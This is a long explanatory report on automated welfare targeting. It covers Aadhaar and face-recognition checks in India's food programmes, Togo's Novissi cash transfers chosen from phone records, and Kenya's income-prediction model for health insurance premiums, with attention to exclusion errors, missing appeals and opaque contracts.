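Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that had no linked Aadhaar number, and listed the removal of these "fake" cards among its achievements. Muralidharan and colleagues counted 144,161 deletions between October 2016 and May 2018, 6% of all cards. About 88% of the deleted cards belonged to real households. Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl whose family's card the state had cancelled, died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger, as Drèze and his co-authors recount in Ideas for India.

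Officials still count deletions as a success. In July 2026, a parliamentary committee noted that states had "weeded out" 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025 and said this had improved targeting, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. Many of those cards may have been duplicates or belonged to people who had died, but the total doesn't show how many deletions wrongly cut off eligible people.

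The committee also found that 99.3% of beneficiaries now have a linked Aadhaar number. Linking, the step that failed most in Jharkhand, is therefore much more reliable today, but about 5.6 million of some 800 million beneficiaries still lack a linked number. Many of them can presumably collect their food through a relative.

### Matching a mother's face

India's nutrition programme for pregnant women, new mothers and children under six runs through about 1.4 million local centres called anganwadis. The women who staff them hand out take-home rations, such as fortified flour mixes, and record their work in a phone app called the Poshan Tracker. The Ministry of Women and Child Development piloted face recognition in the app in August 2024 and made it available nationwide as an option that December. It became compulsory for take-home rations on 1 July 2025.

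The ministry says the check removes duplicate and invented names and ensures that rations go to the people registered for them. In a release carried in 5 Dariya News' *Annapurna Devi chairs meeting of the Parliamentary Consultative Committee* (2025), it also says that the check holds local staff to account, and that women who come in person meet a worker who can advise them on health. The app as a whole replaced 11 handwritten registers. According to the Press Information Bureau, the programme had no system for authenticating beneficiaries before the app.

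These aims are reasonable, and the check does make it harder for a worker to record a ration for a woman who never came. But the ministry has not published how many false claims it has stopped. If most theft in this programme consists of short measures or supplies that never reach the centre, a face scan won't prevent it, just as fingerprints didn't stop Jharkhand's dealers from giving people less than they signed for.

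When a woman registers, the worker enters her Aadhaar details, she provides the one-time password sent to the phone number on her Aadhaar record, and the app checks a live photograph of her against that record. From the next month on, the app compares a new photograph with the one from registration, which it can do offline. A parent or guardian takes the check for young children.

Face-matching software generally reduces two pictures to sets of measurements and scores how similar the sets are. Like Telangana's record matching, it accepts a pair that scores above a threshold. A face that has changed gets a lower score even when the camera, light and network are fine.

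The first face comparison can fail when the photograph on file is old. Decode's *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food to Pregnant Women Across India* (2026), an investigation by the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM, describes a 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand, whom it calls Renu, whose Aadhaar photograph was taken when she was 18. The password for the check was sent to a phone that her husband had taken to a building site in Delhi. She couldn't complete the check and lost her place on the rolls ten weeks after giving birth.

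Pregnancy can make either comparison fail, because it can change a woman's weight, skin pigmentation and hair within months. Preeti, an anaemic woman in Bihar, went without rations for four months of her pregnancy because her face no longer matched a picture from before her marriage. She travelled to the block office twice to update it, and both times staff told her the server was down. She pointed out that a new picture might not help for long, since her face would change again after the birth.

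The second comparison should be easier because the stored picture is more recent, but it fails too. In *When A Face Scan Decides Who Eats And Who Keeps Their Job*, Rizwan (2025) reports watching a woman eight months pregnant try to pass the face scan for the third day running at a centre in Delhi. The worker suggested she cover her head with her scarf, as she had in the stored photograph, and after several attempts the app accepted her.

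How often this happens is unknown. The ministry has not disclosed which software does the matching or what its error rate is. A researcher working with Decode found Google's ML Kit in the app, but Google said the tool can only detect whether a face is present. Some other component must do the matching, so ML Kit's limitations don't show how often the matching fails.

### What a worker can do when the scan fails

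Until the end of June 2025, a worker could tap "skip" to override the facial recognition check and hand over the food, often to a woman she knew. Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* reports that the ministry then removed that option and that workers across the country received messages telling them to reinstall the app.

Some workers gave out food without a match. One told Rizwan that she had visited a new mother at home three times, failed to get a match each time, then gave her the food and made a manual entry, "hoping my supervisor understands". Decode's *India’s Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026) reports that Shyamla Devi, in Jharkhand, stretches supplies for 30 enrolled children to feed the 42 who come. Some of the 42 are off the list because the app couldn't match their mothers. Sharing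 the food keeps them fed, but it leaves the other children with smaller portions and hides the problem from anyone relying on the app's data.

The ministry has added official alternatives. The app can match faces offline, and a woman who can't travel may nominate someone else to collect her food. In December 2025, after nearly 10,000 workers protested in Karnataka, officials promised to accept other identity documents. An update the following February let pregnant women and new mothers register with papers such as a voter card, if a supervisor approves. Decode reports that this route still requires facial recognition. The update should help women whose Aadhaar records are the obstacle, but it doesn't restore workers' power to confirm a woman's identity themselves on the spot.

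The 1515 helpline takes calls in 17 languages, but Preeti had never heard of it. In *Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme* (2025), the ministry described it to Parliament as a way for workers to register grievances. The ministry's records don't separate workers' complaints from those of beneficiaries.

Indian courts have generally required an alternative for people whose identity check fails. When the Supreme Court allowed governments to demand Aadhaar for welfare in 2018, it told them to provide override mechanisms. In 2018 and again in 2021, the Bombay High Court ordered that people with Aadhaar-linking problems be given grain, holding that "technology shall not be a rider for implementation of the scheme". Some anganwadi unions challenged the face check itself in the same court in December 2025.

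### What the official counts leave out

In mid-2026, opposition members asked in two parliamentary questions how many people had received their food late or not at all because of the app, the face check or the passwords. The ministry instead reported that 97.87% of the 43.7 million active, eligible beneficiaries had completed registration and face matching as of June 2026, up from 70.82% in July 2025, according to Kashmir Life's *98.30 Per Cent e-KYC, Face Matching Achieved in Jammu Kashmir*.

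That leaves 932,322 people unmatched, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). The match rate was 99.94% in Karnataka but 74.99% in Arunachal Pradesh, a mountainous state in the far north-east. These figures don't show whether the unmatched people received food by another route, received it late or went without. They also don't show how many of the 42.8 million people who did match had to come back three days in a row.

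A rising match rate can be a bad sign. Workers told Decode that supervisors pressed them to show 100% completion and often instructed them to replace women who kept failing the check with others who could pass. Suppose a centre has 50 women on its list and five fail, for a rate of 90%. If the worker deletes four of the five, the rate rises to 98%, but those four women lose their rations.

It is unclear how much this has contributed to the national improvement, much of which probably reflects genuine registrations. The national totals can't be used to work this out, because the ministry has changed which beneficiaries it counts. Earlier in July 2026 it reported a rate of 97.65% among 48.1 million "eligible" beneficiaries, according to Kashmir Life's *Over 3,100 Anganwadi Centres in Jammu Kashmir Using Offline Poshan Tracker Mode* (2026). Its later answer counted "active" beneficiaries instead,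 of whom there were 4.4 million fewer.

Decode makes a much larger claim, that nearly half of eligible beneficiaries "had been locked out" by the end of 2025. It rests on ministry figures that Madhukalya's *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take-Home Ration scheme* had reported that January. According to those figures, 47.3 million people were eligible and 27.9 million, or 52.68%, had received rations through face recognition. The percentage doesn't match the counts, since 27.9 million is 59% of 47.3 million, which leaves 41% with no ration recorded through the face check.

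A record can also be missing for reasons other than a refusal by the system. Some women got food without a successful scan, as the manual entry in Delhi shows. Many centres in Jharkhand had received no supplies for two months, so they had nothing to hand out whatever result the app gave. Distribution schedules differ between states, as the ministry noted in *Take Home Ration Distribution Under ICDS* (2025), so some people may not have been due a ration in the period counted. Others had stopped coming. Staff in a tribal district told Della Lena and Crispino (*In Andhra’s tribal Anganwadis, digital apps are adding to workers’ burdens*, 2026) that eligible women sometimes give up because the procedures are complicated and often fail. The check in effect excluded those women, though it may never have rejected them.

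Conversely, a successful match does not prove that anyone received food. In Jharkhand, workers were still scanning faces when they had no food to hand out, because women who missed the scans could drop off the list.

The ministry could reduce the uncertainty with data it already holds. As of May 2026, the app had recorded 55 million people as receiving supplementary food on at least 15 days, according to IANS's *'Poshan Tracker' logs 8.93 crore beneficiaries, achieves nationwide coverage* (2026). The ministry could look up the 932,322 unmatched people in those delivery records to see how many had no food recorded, and workers could then visit a sample to find out why. It would have to find women like Renu in older copies of the list, since they are no longer on the current one.

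## Togo: choosing aid recipients from phone records and paying by mobile money

India's food programmes check people against existing lists of poor households. Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, had no such list when Covid-19 arrived in March 2020. Its last census, in 2011, had not asked about income or wealth, and officials could not survey households door to door during a lockdown.

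In April 2020, Togo's government launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi, which means "solidarity" in the Ewe language. It began with informal workers around the capital, Lomé, such as hairdressers and taxi drivers. Officials identified them from the voter register, which lists people's occupations and home areas.

That November the government extended Novissi to poor rural areas, where occupations vary less. GiveDirectly, an American charity that gives cash to people in poverty, paid for the expansion, but there wasn't enough money for everyone. University researchers from the United States and Germany therefore built a model that used phone records to choose recipients.

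### From satellite image to payment

The researchers began with a map of Togo divided into squares 2.4 kilometres across. A model trained on household surveys used satellite images and other data to estimate each square's wealth. Metal roofs and good roads, for example, suggest wealth. The researchers averaged these estimates for each of the 397 cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units. The programme started in the 100 poorest cantons and later added the next 100.

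They then had to find the poorest people within those cantons. In September 2020 they surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers who appeared to live there. Measuring what a household consumes takes a long interview, so they asked about traits such as education and possessions, and used a proxy means test to estimate consumption from the answers.

The researchers matched these estimates to the respondents' phone records, with the respondents' consent. The records show the time, length, recipient and cell tower of each call, along with texts, data use and mobile money transactions. (Mobile money is an account held on a phone number, with local agents who take in and pay out cash.) The researchers used the records to calculate roughly 1,000 measures for each subscriber, such as the number of contacts or the average mobile money balance. They then trained an algorithm to predict consumption from these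 measures and used it to estimate the consumption of every active subscriber in Togo.

These estimates were rough. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.41 between the phone model's predictions and the proxy means test. The predictions therefore account for about 17% of the variation in the proxy, which explains only about half of the variation in consumption. Much of the predictive power came from location, since using only data on where people made their calls gave a correlation of 0.35.

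The researchers set a cut-off of $1.25 a day and gave the government a list of about 750,000 phone numbers below it. The budget largely determined the cut-off, since there was enough money for about 29% of the people who registered in the eligible cantons.

To apply, a person dialled *855# on any basic phone and entered their surname, the number on their voter card and a security code printed on it. Software checked the card, whether the applicant's home canton was eligible and whether the phone number was on the list, then accepted or refused the application without an official having to review it. It paid successful applicants by mobile money, often within minutes. Women received five instalments of about $15 each, and men received five of about $12. By August 2021 the rural phase had paid 138,531 people.

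### What "4 to 21% fewer errors" means in people

The researchers who built the model also evaluated it. They treated the poorest 29% of survey respondents as the people who should be paid. They then simulated how many of these people each method would miss in the first 100 rural cantons and in a hypothetical national programme.

| Method | Missed per 100 of the poorest, rural programme | Missed per 100 of the poorest, national simulation |
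|---|---|---|
| Choose people at random | 70 | 71 |
| Pay the poorest cantons | 67 | 52 |
| Pay the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61 | 55 |
| Pay farm workers first | 59 | 48 |
| Phone model | 53 | 50 |

Aiken and colleagues found that the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21% compared with the geographic options the government had considered. The error rate fell from 67% to 53% in the rural programme, a 21% reduction, and from 52% to 50% in the national simulation, a 4% reduction.

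The first stage of the rural programme was meant to pay about 60,000 people. At these rates, the phone model would reach about 28,200 people in the poorest group, compared with 23,400 from paying the poorest prefectures and 19,800 from paying the poorest cantons. Reaching another 4,800 to 8,400 very poor people on the same budget is a substantial gain, but the model would still miss more than half of the people it was meant to find.

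Most of the people paid by mistake were probably poor too, just not among the very poorest, which makes these inclusion errors less serious. By the proxy's estimate, about three-quarters of the rural respondents were living on less than $1.90 a day.

The phone model did worse than methods that need a registry of every household. In the national simulation, it missed 50% of the poorest people, compared with 46% for an index of household possessions, 40% for a ten-question scorecard and 37% for a proxy means test. The comparison overstates the accuracy of the proxy means test, because the researchers had calibrated it on the same survey and real registries go out of date. Togo also had no such registry. The results support using phone records in an emergency, but they give little reason not to build a registry when there is time.

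Another weakness of the rural results is that the researchers trained the phone model to predict the proxy means test and then judged it against that same proxy. If the proxy wrongly classed a household as comfortable, the model could learn the mistake and the evaluation would count it as correct. It is somewhat reassuring that, in the national simulation, the phone model gained little relative to the other methods when the researchers changed the benchmark from consumption to the proxy.

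Visiting people would have tested the targeting better. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*, the researchers planned to interview recipients, neighbours and village leaders in early 2021 to document targeting errors. A new wave of Covid-19 forced them to postpone their large in-person survey indefinitely.

J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* reports that the payments improved recipients' food security and mental health. J-PAL, a research network that includes several of the model's builders, takes this as a sign that the programme reached vulnerable households effectively. But the benefits to recipients don't show how many poorer people the programme missed.

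### People the fairness tests left out

The researchers also checked whether the model treated some groups unfairly. They compared people's wealth rankings in the phone predictions with those in the household survey, by gender, ethnicity, religion, age and other traits. The differences were small, and no group was much more likely to be wrongly excluded. Choosing recipients by area produced the largest imbalances between groups.

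However, these tests covered only the 4,171 of 6,171 surveyed households whose phone number matched the operators' records. In rural areas, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. Women still made up 52% of the recipients in the rural phase, so sharing phones and SIM cards probably closed much of the gap. But the record of a shared SIM card may mostly reflect calls by someone other than the applicant.

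About 15% of households had no phone, and in rural areas the share was 23%. Households that gave the surveyors no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day on average, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. People without phones could buy a cheap SIM card and register on a borrowed phone, as Innovations for Poverty Action suggested. But the model could score only SIM cards that someone had used between March and September 2020, so a card bought in November could not be on the list.

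In November and December 2020, 27% of registrations came from SIM cards with no matching phone record. Some were probably spare cards in households that had already registered, but the software had no poverty estimate for any of them.

Registration was another obstacle. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register. Of everyone who tried, 72% succeeded, after four attempts on average. Even among the poorest people who had a voter card and registered, the model selected only 61%.

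### What a refused applicant was told

After registering, applicants received a text message that included the sentence "We will contact you if you are eligible", according to Debenedetti (2021), in *Togo’s Novissi Cash Transfer*. Lawson, Koudeka and colleagues (2023), in *Novissi Togo*, explain that ineligible applicants heard nothing more, because they might qualify later if the programme added their canton or changed its criteria. If they called the hotline, the operator told them the same thing. (Elsewhere the paper describes a text telling applicants their eligibility status, but its detailed account shows only successful applicants getting one.)

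About 381,000 of the rural phase's 519,972 registrations did not lead to payment. Many came from people who lived outside the eligible cantons or were above the cut-off. They heard nothing, so they could not tell which reason applied or whether the programme had made a decision at all.

Applicants could complain through a free 24-hour phone line or the *855# menu. The call centre produced a daily report of complaints received and resolved. It is unclear how many complaints were about refusals, or whether any refusal was reversed.

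To protect privacy, the researchers gave the government only the list of eligible phone numbers. Neither the government nor GiveDirectly saw anyone's poverty score or call records, so call-centre operators could not see why a number was missing and would have struggled to explain a refusal. Rerunning the model on the same phone records would have produced the same score. A useful review would have needed new evidence, such as the applicant's answers to the survey questions behind the proxy.

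The hotline did help stop one kind of fraud. Some polling stations still displayed voter lists from the February 2020 election, so people could try to register with someone else's voter number. After callers reported fraudulent attempts, the ministry began asking for the security code printed on voter cards but not on the public lists. Although a caller may well discover that someone has used her voter number, she has no way of knowing that a model has overestimated her consumption.

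A committee of ministers supervised the programme, a university ethics board reviewed the research, and GiveDirectly phoned recipients and other community members. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the payments. International Budget Partnership's *Togo’s Gender-Sensitive Cash Transfer Program* praised Novissi's transparency, citing its dedicated website.

But these checks were much better at finding wrong payments than wrong refusals. Auditors could confirm that the money went to phone numbers on the list, but only the researchers had the data to judge whether the right people were on it. To their credit, they published an error rate of 53% for their own model, while Telangana has published nothing comparable about its record-matching software.

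### How the model goes out of date

Phone habits change as prices fall, people buy smartphones or a family's income drops. To test the effect, Aiken and colleagues trained a model on data from 2018–19 and used it to predict poverty in 2020. It missed 5 to 7 more of every 100 poor people than an up-to-date model did, losing most of the advantage over choosing recipients by area. The 2018–19 and 2020 surveys also differed in method and coverage, so the model's age may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

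Old phone records also cause problems because people change numbers. Of the numbers in the 2020 survey, 21% had not been on the network in 2019, so the researchers could not use the older records to score them. A government that adopts this method should therefore expect to pay for new surveys regularly. The researchers ran another survey in spring 2021, when Novissi expanded to the second 100 cantons.

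People may also learn which phone habits qualify them for aid. If low phone use makes someone eligible, they can make fewer calls or move some of them to a second SIM card. This was unlikely in Novissi's first rural round, because the model used calls made before registration opened. It becomes more likely when a programme selects recipients this way again.

Simple rules are the easiest to exploit. *Scaling Up Social Assistance Where Data Is Scarce* (Okamura, Ohlenburg and Tesliuc, 2024) describes a government programme in Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo, that excluded people who had a smartphone or a data plan, made international calls or spent more than $5 a month on their phone. An official could easily explain those rules to a refused applicant, who could then get round them next time. A model with 1,000 inputs is harder to cheat but also much harder to explain.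 It can also be more accurate. In rural Togo, choosing the people who spent least on calls and texts would have missed 68% of the poorest, barely better than choosing at random.

Even an up-to-date model may miss people whom a crisis has just made poor. As Okamura and colleagues point out, Novissi's model identified people whose phone use resembled that of people who were poor before the pandemic. A later study in four countries, summarised by J-PAL, found that phone records predict lasting forms of poverty, such as a lack of possessions, better than changeable ones such as food insecurity. This is a problem for an emergency programme, because a trader who lost her income in April might still have had the phone record of someone well off.

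### What payment records can and cannot prove

Mobile money makes some checks much easier. In Togo, the phone companies had their own records of how much money reached each account, whereas the machine an Indian ration dealer uses records the amount of grain that the dealer enters. Auditors in Togo compared the programme's records with the phone companies' every day, so they could look for missing, late or unauthorised payments without visiting a village, which is valuable in a country with few auditors.

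But the record tracks the money only as far as the account. Most Novissi recipients withdrew or spent the money within 48 hours, usually by taking it out as cash. If a mobile money agent handed over less cash than the amount withdrawn, the record would look normal. The record also identifies only a SIM card, which someone other than the intended recipient may be holding.

Some GiveDirectly staff exploited that gap in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, in a programme separate from Novissi. The charity normally has recipients register their SIM cards with independent mobile money agents, but it let its own staff register the cards in South Kivu province, where violence made travel dangerous. GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023) explains that some of these staff registered cards in recipients' names, kept those cards and put different ones in the recipients' phones. From August 2022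 the charity's payments went to the stolen cards, and the thieves worked with outsiders, including mobile money agents, to move the money on.

Comparing payment records, as Togo's auditors did, would not have exposed this theft, because the money went to exactly the accounts on GiveDirectly's list. The charity also sent auditors to villages and ran a call centre that contacted recipients. But the main conspirators held senior positions and recruited people in every department, and these recruits suppressed complaints from families. The conspirators chose the most remote villages because they expected few people there to complain.

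In January 2023, newly hired auditors noticed signs of fraud in another GiveDirectly programme, in nearby Ituri province, before its payments had started. The charity stopped that programme and then found similar signs in South Kivu. With help from the local prosecutor's office, it obtained the phone company's records, which showed money moving from the stolen SIM cards to other accounts. The records were good evidence of the theft, but the charity obtained them only after people outside the conspiracy had become suspicious.

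The thieves diverted five months of payments from about 1,900 families, and the final loss was just under $1.2 million. GiveDirectly pointed out that this was 0.8% of the money it delivered worldwide in 2022, but it was a much larger share of the aid planned for South Kivu. Beasley (2023), in *GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme*, reported that the charity had intended to give families there $7 million over two years. Even its first estimate of the theft, $900,000, was about 13% of that amount.

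GiveDirectly recovered only $11,500 and promised to repay the families itself. It restarted payments in February 2024, a year after stopping them. Meanwhile, some families had gone into debt expecting the money, according to The African Mirror's *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts*. One mother of six would speak only anonymously because she feared losing future aid.

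Her fear is a good reason to have a complaints line independent of the people who distribute the money. GiveDirectly has since set up an external whistleblowing line, stopped staff from moving between its call centre and field teams, and added controls on staff registering SIM cards. Novissi was less exposed to this fraud because people registered by phone and no field worker needed to handle their SIM cards.

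### Phone-based selection since Novissi

By 2026, governments and GiveDirectly had used related digital methods to reach more than 300,000 people and households, according to J-PAL. A 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, paid 12,800 low-income households. It took three and a half months instead of the usual nine, and operating costs were 40% lower. GiveDirectly also used phone-based selection to help 22,000 households in areas of Bangladesh that host Rohingya refugees.

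J-PAL's summary of later research suggests that household surveys are usually better for small programmes because they are more accurate. Phone records make more sense when a government must assess very many people, since assessing each extra person costs almost nothing once the model exists.

Low phone ownership can still rule the method out. In an earlier pilot in Malawi, only about 36% of households owned a phone, and recipients with phones were about 20% wealthier than those without, according to a summary of *Scaling Up Social Assistance Where Data Is Scarce*. Even a perfect model based on phone records would miss most households there unless the programme had another way to find them.

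Togo is now building a permanent system. The World Economic Forum's *How Togo is charting its digital inclusion journey through innovative solutions* (2023) describes a planned social registry that would use AI to reassess vulnerable households continuously and determine who is eligible for benefits. The government aims to use $100 million from the World Bank to reach the 1.8 million people in extreme poverty, according to Cheney's *Lessons from Togo on using technology to improve lives* (2023). It has also been issuing a national identity number, which could help people who have no voter card. More than six million people had one by the end of 2025, according to Togo First's *Togo expands biometric identification drive to Plateaux Region*.

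Explaining refusals matters more when a registry is permanent. A family that Novissi's model wrongly excluded lost a few months of emergency payments, but a family misclassified in a permanent registry could go without help for years. If the government still doesn't let the staff who answer complaints see the scores, they will be no better able to explain or correct a refusal than Novissi's call centre was.

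## Kenya: an income-prediction model that sets health insurance premiums

Kenya uses a proxy means test to set health insurance premiums, the same kind of test that Togo's researchers used as a benchmark for their phone model. The Social Health Authority (SHA), which runs the country's public health insurance, asks families without a salary about things like their roof, toilet and radio. A model predicts their income from the answers, and SHA charges them 2.75% of the predicted income.

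SHA replaced the National Health Insurance Fund in October 2024. Under the old fund, employers deducted contributions from salaries, and informal workers could join for a flat KSh 500 a month, though few did. By 2023 only about a quarter of Kenyans had health cover, according to allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026). The new law made registration compulsory and tied contributions to income. But the government doesn't know what most people earn, because 83% of workers are in the informal economy and have no reliable income records, according to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication.

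Kenya had already tried relying on local people to identify poor families. In 2020/21, community health volunteers and village elders listed families for a free insurance scheme. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024), a brief from a Kenyan health research programme, found that chiefs and politicians influenced who got on the lists, sometimes to reward supporters. Many families never learned that they were covered, and only 48% of the 882,291 enrolled households completed biometric registration. A formula at least uses the same questions for every family and gives a local chief less room to favour his supporters.

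### From a household's answers to a bill

To build a proxy means test, a government needs a survey that records what households own and what they consume. Economists usually prefer consumption to income for this purpose because people report their spending more accurately. Kenya used a 2021 survey of about 17,000 households.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that later reconstructed the model, explains that SHA used linear regression on 43 household traits. The equation has this form:

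log(consumption per person) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

Each x is a household's answer, such as the number of rooms, or 1 if it has a radio and 0 if it doesn't. Each b is the weight on that answer, and a is a constant. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit such an equation, finds the weights that minimise the total squared difference between the surveyed households' predicted and actual log consumption. SHA uses separate weights for rural and urban households, so an extra room may count for more in a town.

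The logarithm keeps a few very rich households from dominating the result. It also makes the weights multiply predicted consumption instead of adding to it. For example, a weight of 0.10 raises any household's predicted consumption by about 10.5%. Errors multiply too, so if the model overpredicts a household's log consumption by 0.5, the premium is about 65% too high.

To calculate a premium, SHA has to convert the model's prediction from a logarithm to shillings and from income per person to household income. It then charges 2.75% of that income, with a minimum of KSh 300 a month. A household with an income of KSh 12,000 a month should pay KSh 330. If the model predicts 30,000, the household pays 825, which is 6.9% of its real income, and overpays by KSh 5,940 a year. The minimum applies to households with incomes below about KSh 10,900 a month, so one living on 5,000 would pay 6% of its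 income even if the model predicted that income exactly.

A family can also miss out on free insurance if the model overpredicts its income. The government should pay the premiums of households too poor to contribute, and KEMRI-Wellcome notes that the government relies on proxy means testing to identify them.

Africa Uncensored, the Kenyan newsroom that worked with Lighthouse Reports, shows how each answer changes a household's predicted income in *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026). Its illustrative couple grow maize in Murang'a County and have two children. Owning their home adds KSh 3,287 to their predicted income, a phone adds 2,970 and electricity adds 2,139, while an iron roof subtracts 1,710. The model predicts an income of KSh 18,500, but they actually have 11,000, so they would pay about KSh 509 a month instead of 303.

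Some adjustments look backwards. A concrete floor subtracts KSh 2,338, while mud walls add KSh 126. This can happen because the regression estimates each weight while holding the other traits fixed, but a family could hardly guess which of its answers had raised its premium. The answers also wouldn't show that this couple had just had a bad harvest.

### Why the poorest are overcharged

Two families can give identical answers even though one has twice as much to live on. The model has to give both the same prediction, roughly the average for families like them, which is too high for the poorer family and too low for the richer one. The less the questions reveal about consumption, the closer the predictions are to the overall average.

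R-squared measures how much they reveal. It is the share of the variation in log consumption that the model accounts for, and in the reconstructed model it was 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. It also determines how far predictions shrink towards the average. Write y for a household's true log consumption and p for the model's prediction. Ordinary least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the predictions, so the covariance of p and y equals the variance of p. That variance is R-squared times the variance of y. The slope of the best straight line through the predictions, plotted against the truth, is the covariance divided by the variance of y, which leaves R-squared:

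average distance of prediction from the mean = R-squared × distance of truth from the mean

A rural household 1.5 standard deviations below average is therefore predicted to be only about 0.69 standard deviations below (0.46 × 1.5). The bills in the table are calculated using an invented standard deviation of 0.6 for log consumption and leave out the minimum premium.

| True log consumption | Typical rural prediction | Rural bill | Typical urban prediction | Urban bill |
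|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 standard deviations below average | 0.69 below | 63% too high | 0.99 below | 36% too high |
| Average | Average | About right | Average | About right |
| 1.5 standard deviations above average | 0.69 above | 38% too low | 0.99 above | 26% too low |

The model overcharges poor households without any coding error. Among households with the same prediction, true log consumption averages close to that prediction, so an official could truthfully say that the model is accurate on average. The overcharging shows up only when one compares predicted with true consumption among households that really are poor.

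Questions that reveal more about consumption would reduce the problem. Otherwise, SHA could lower everyone's predicted income. This would bring poor households' bills closer to what they should be, but SHA would undercharge richer households even more and raise less money.

### Warnings before the launch

The designers knew about this trade-off. David Khaoya, a health economist, worked on the model in 2023 for Palladium, a US-funded consultancy advising the health ministry. He told the journalists that the government chose to prioritise assessing wealthier households correctly, even if that meant overcharging poor ones. He said a poor person who pays too much can appeal, but a rich person who pays too little will never "own up".

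His argument has some force, since an error is more likely to be found if somebody has a reason to complain about it. But it makes the fairness of the whole system depend on the appeals process.

One source told The Elephant that the International Labour Organization and the World Bank had warned that the model would poorly predict informal workers' irregular earnings. An anonymous engineer who helped build it said that when the first revenue estimates came in, the government asked whether the model could have "a higher yield". It is unclear whether anyone acted on the request, but raising every prediction would have made the overcharging of poor households worse.

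The government published the formula in its official gazette in March 2024, but didn't say which household traits the formula used. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, said the formula "could as well have been written in ancient Egyptian".

SHA also hired IDinsight, an international data consultancy, to evaluate the model. IDinsight called it "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" in a report that stayed private until the journalists obtained a copy. The survey had too many middle-income households and very few from pockets of poverty, and several economic shocks had made it out of date. IDinsight considered that, without new data, the model was "highly likely to miscalculate" what people should pay.

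No new national survey was available. IDinsight collected some data of its own, proposed changes to the model and recommended a way for people to contest their premiums. In late September 2024, days before the launch, it estimated that its changes would improve predictions for low-income households by 7%. It would not guarantee an overall improvement and said it couldn't give accuracy figures without current, nationally representative data, but SHA went ahead with the launch.

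In their summary of the investigation for Africa Uncensored, Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues write that the consultants considered the algorithm essentially unfixable. The published extracts support only a weaker claim, that the model needed new data and the launch date left no time to collect it. That is still a strong case for delaying the launch, or for charging everyone in the informal sector the minimum premium until the data arrived.

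### A system the state doesn't own

The Auditor-General, Nancy Gathungu, gave the next warning, about the digital system on which SHA runs. Ndungu (2025), in *State sinks Ksh.104.8B into SHA system it neither owns nor controls*, reported her findings on the KSh 104.8 billion contract. The consortium that supplies the system keeps the software and all the intellectual property. According to The Star, only the infrastructure passes to the state. The government chose the consortium without competitive bidding, which Gathungu found unconstitutional, and any dispute goes to arbitration in London.

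David Ndii, who chairs the president's council of economic advisers, replied that the government had "not spent one Ksh on it". In Kenyans.co.ke's *David Ndii Dismisses Reports That Govt Spent Ksh104 Billion on SHA System*, he explains that the KSh 104 billion consists of user fees payable over ten years, which he puts at about KSh 50 per hospital visit. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought the money had already been spent, but it doesn't address who owns the system or why there was no competition for the contract. The fees also still come out of money meant for healthcare.

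The Auditor-General examined the platform and its contract, so her findings don't establish that the suppliers own the premium formula, which the government had put into law. Someone still has to update the software whenever the formula changes. In its report, IDinsight left that job to employees of SHA and Safaricom, a telecoms company, and neither organisation answered the journalists' questions about whether the employees had done it.

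Replacing the system could be even harder. Ndungu quotes a contract clause that bars government agencies from using any part of the system "to build a competing product or service". Under that wording, Kenya could presumably still commission a better premium formula from its own statisticians, but The Star describes a broader ban on developing anything with similar functions.

The consortium also collects 2.5% of every contribution. It would earn about KSh 21 from a monthly premium of KSh 825 and KSh 8 from one of KSh 330, so it gains when the model overestimates income. There is no evidence that the consortium influenced the predictions, but an agency that lowered premiums would cut its supplier's income as well as its own.

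### How the journalists got the formula

In August 2025, Africa Uncensored used Kenya's Access to Information Act to ask SHA for the model's exact formula, variables and weights. SHA didn't acknowledge the request. The journalists complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered SHA to respond. In November, SHA sent a ten-page document that identified the survey, listed the variables and gave the form of the equation, but left out the weights.

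Without the weights, a family can't check its own bill. The journalists could estimate them because Kenya's national statistics bureau gives researchers access to the survey data and supplied the few variables missing from its online catalogue. Ordinary least squares normally has only one solution for a given set of households and variables, so anyone who prepares the data in the same way should get the same weights. Outsiders could not have done this with Telangana's record-matching software, because the state holds both the code and the records.

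The team fitted the equation to 80% of the households, separately for rural and urban areas, and tested it on the other 20%. Testing on separate households matters because a model tends to look better on the data used to fit it. The R-squared values were close to those in a working paper on the same data, co-written by at least one researcher involved in SHA's early work. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the reconstruction, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

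### What the reconstruction found

Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and The Guardian published the results in May 2026. The model overpredicted consumption for 80% of the poorest households and predicted it correctly for 16%. It underpredicted consumption for more than 60% of the wealthiest households.

They also tested whether the model could identify the poor as a group. It missed 39% of the households in the poorest two-fifths and more than half of those in the poorest quarter, placing them in a higher group. Choosing households at random would miss 60% and 75%, so the model does help identify the poor. These error rates are not unusually high for a proxy means test. A report for Australia's aid agency found that in four other countries, such tests classed between 44% and 71% of poor households as not poor, although the definitions of "poor" may not be comparable.

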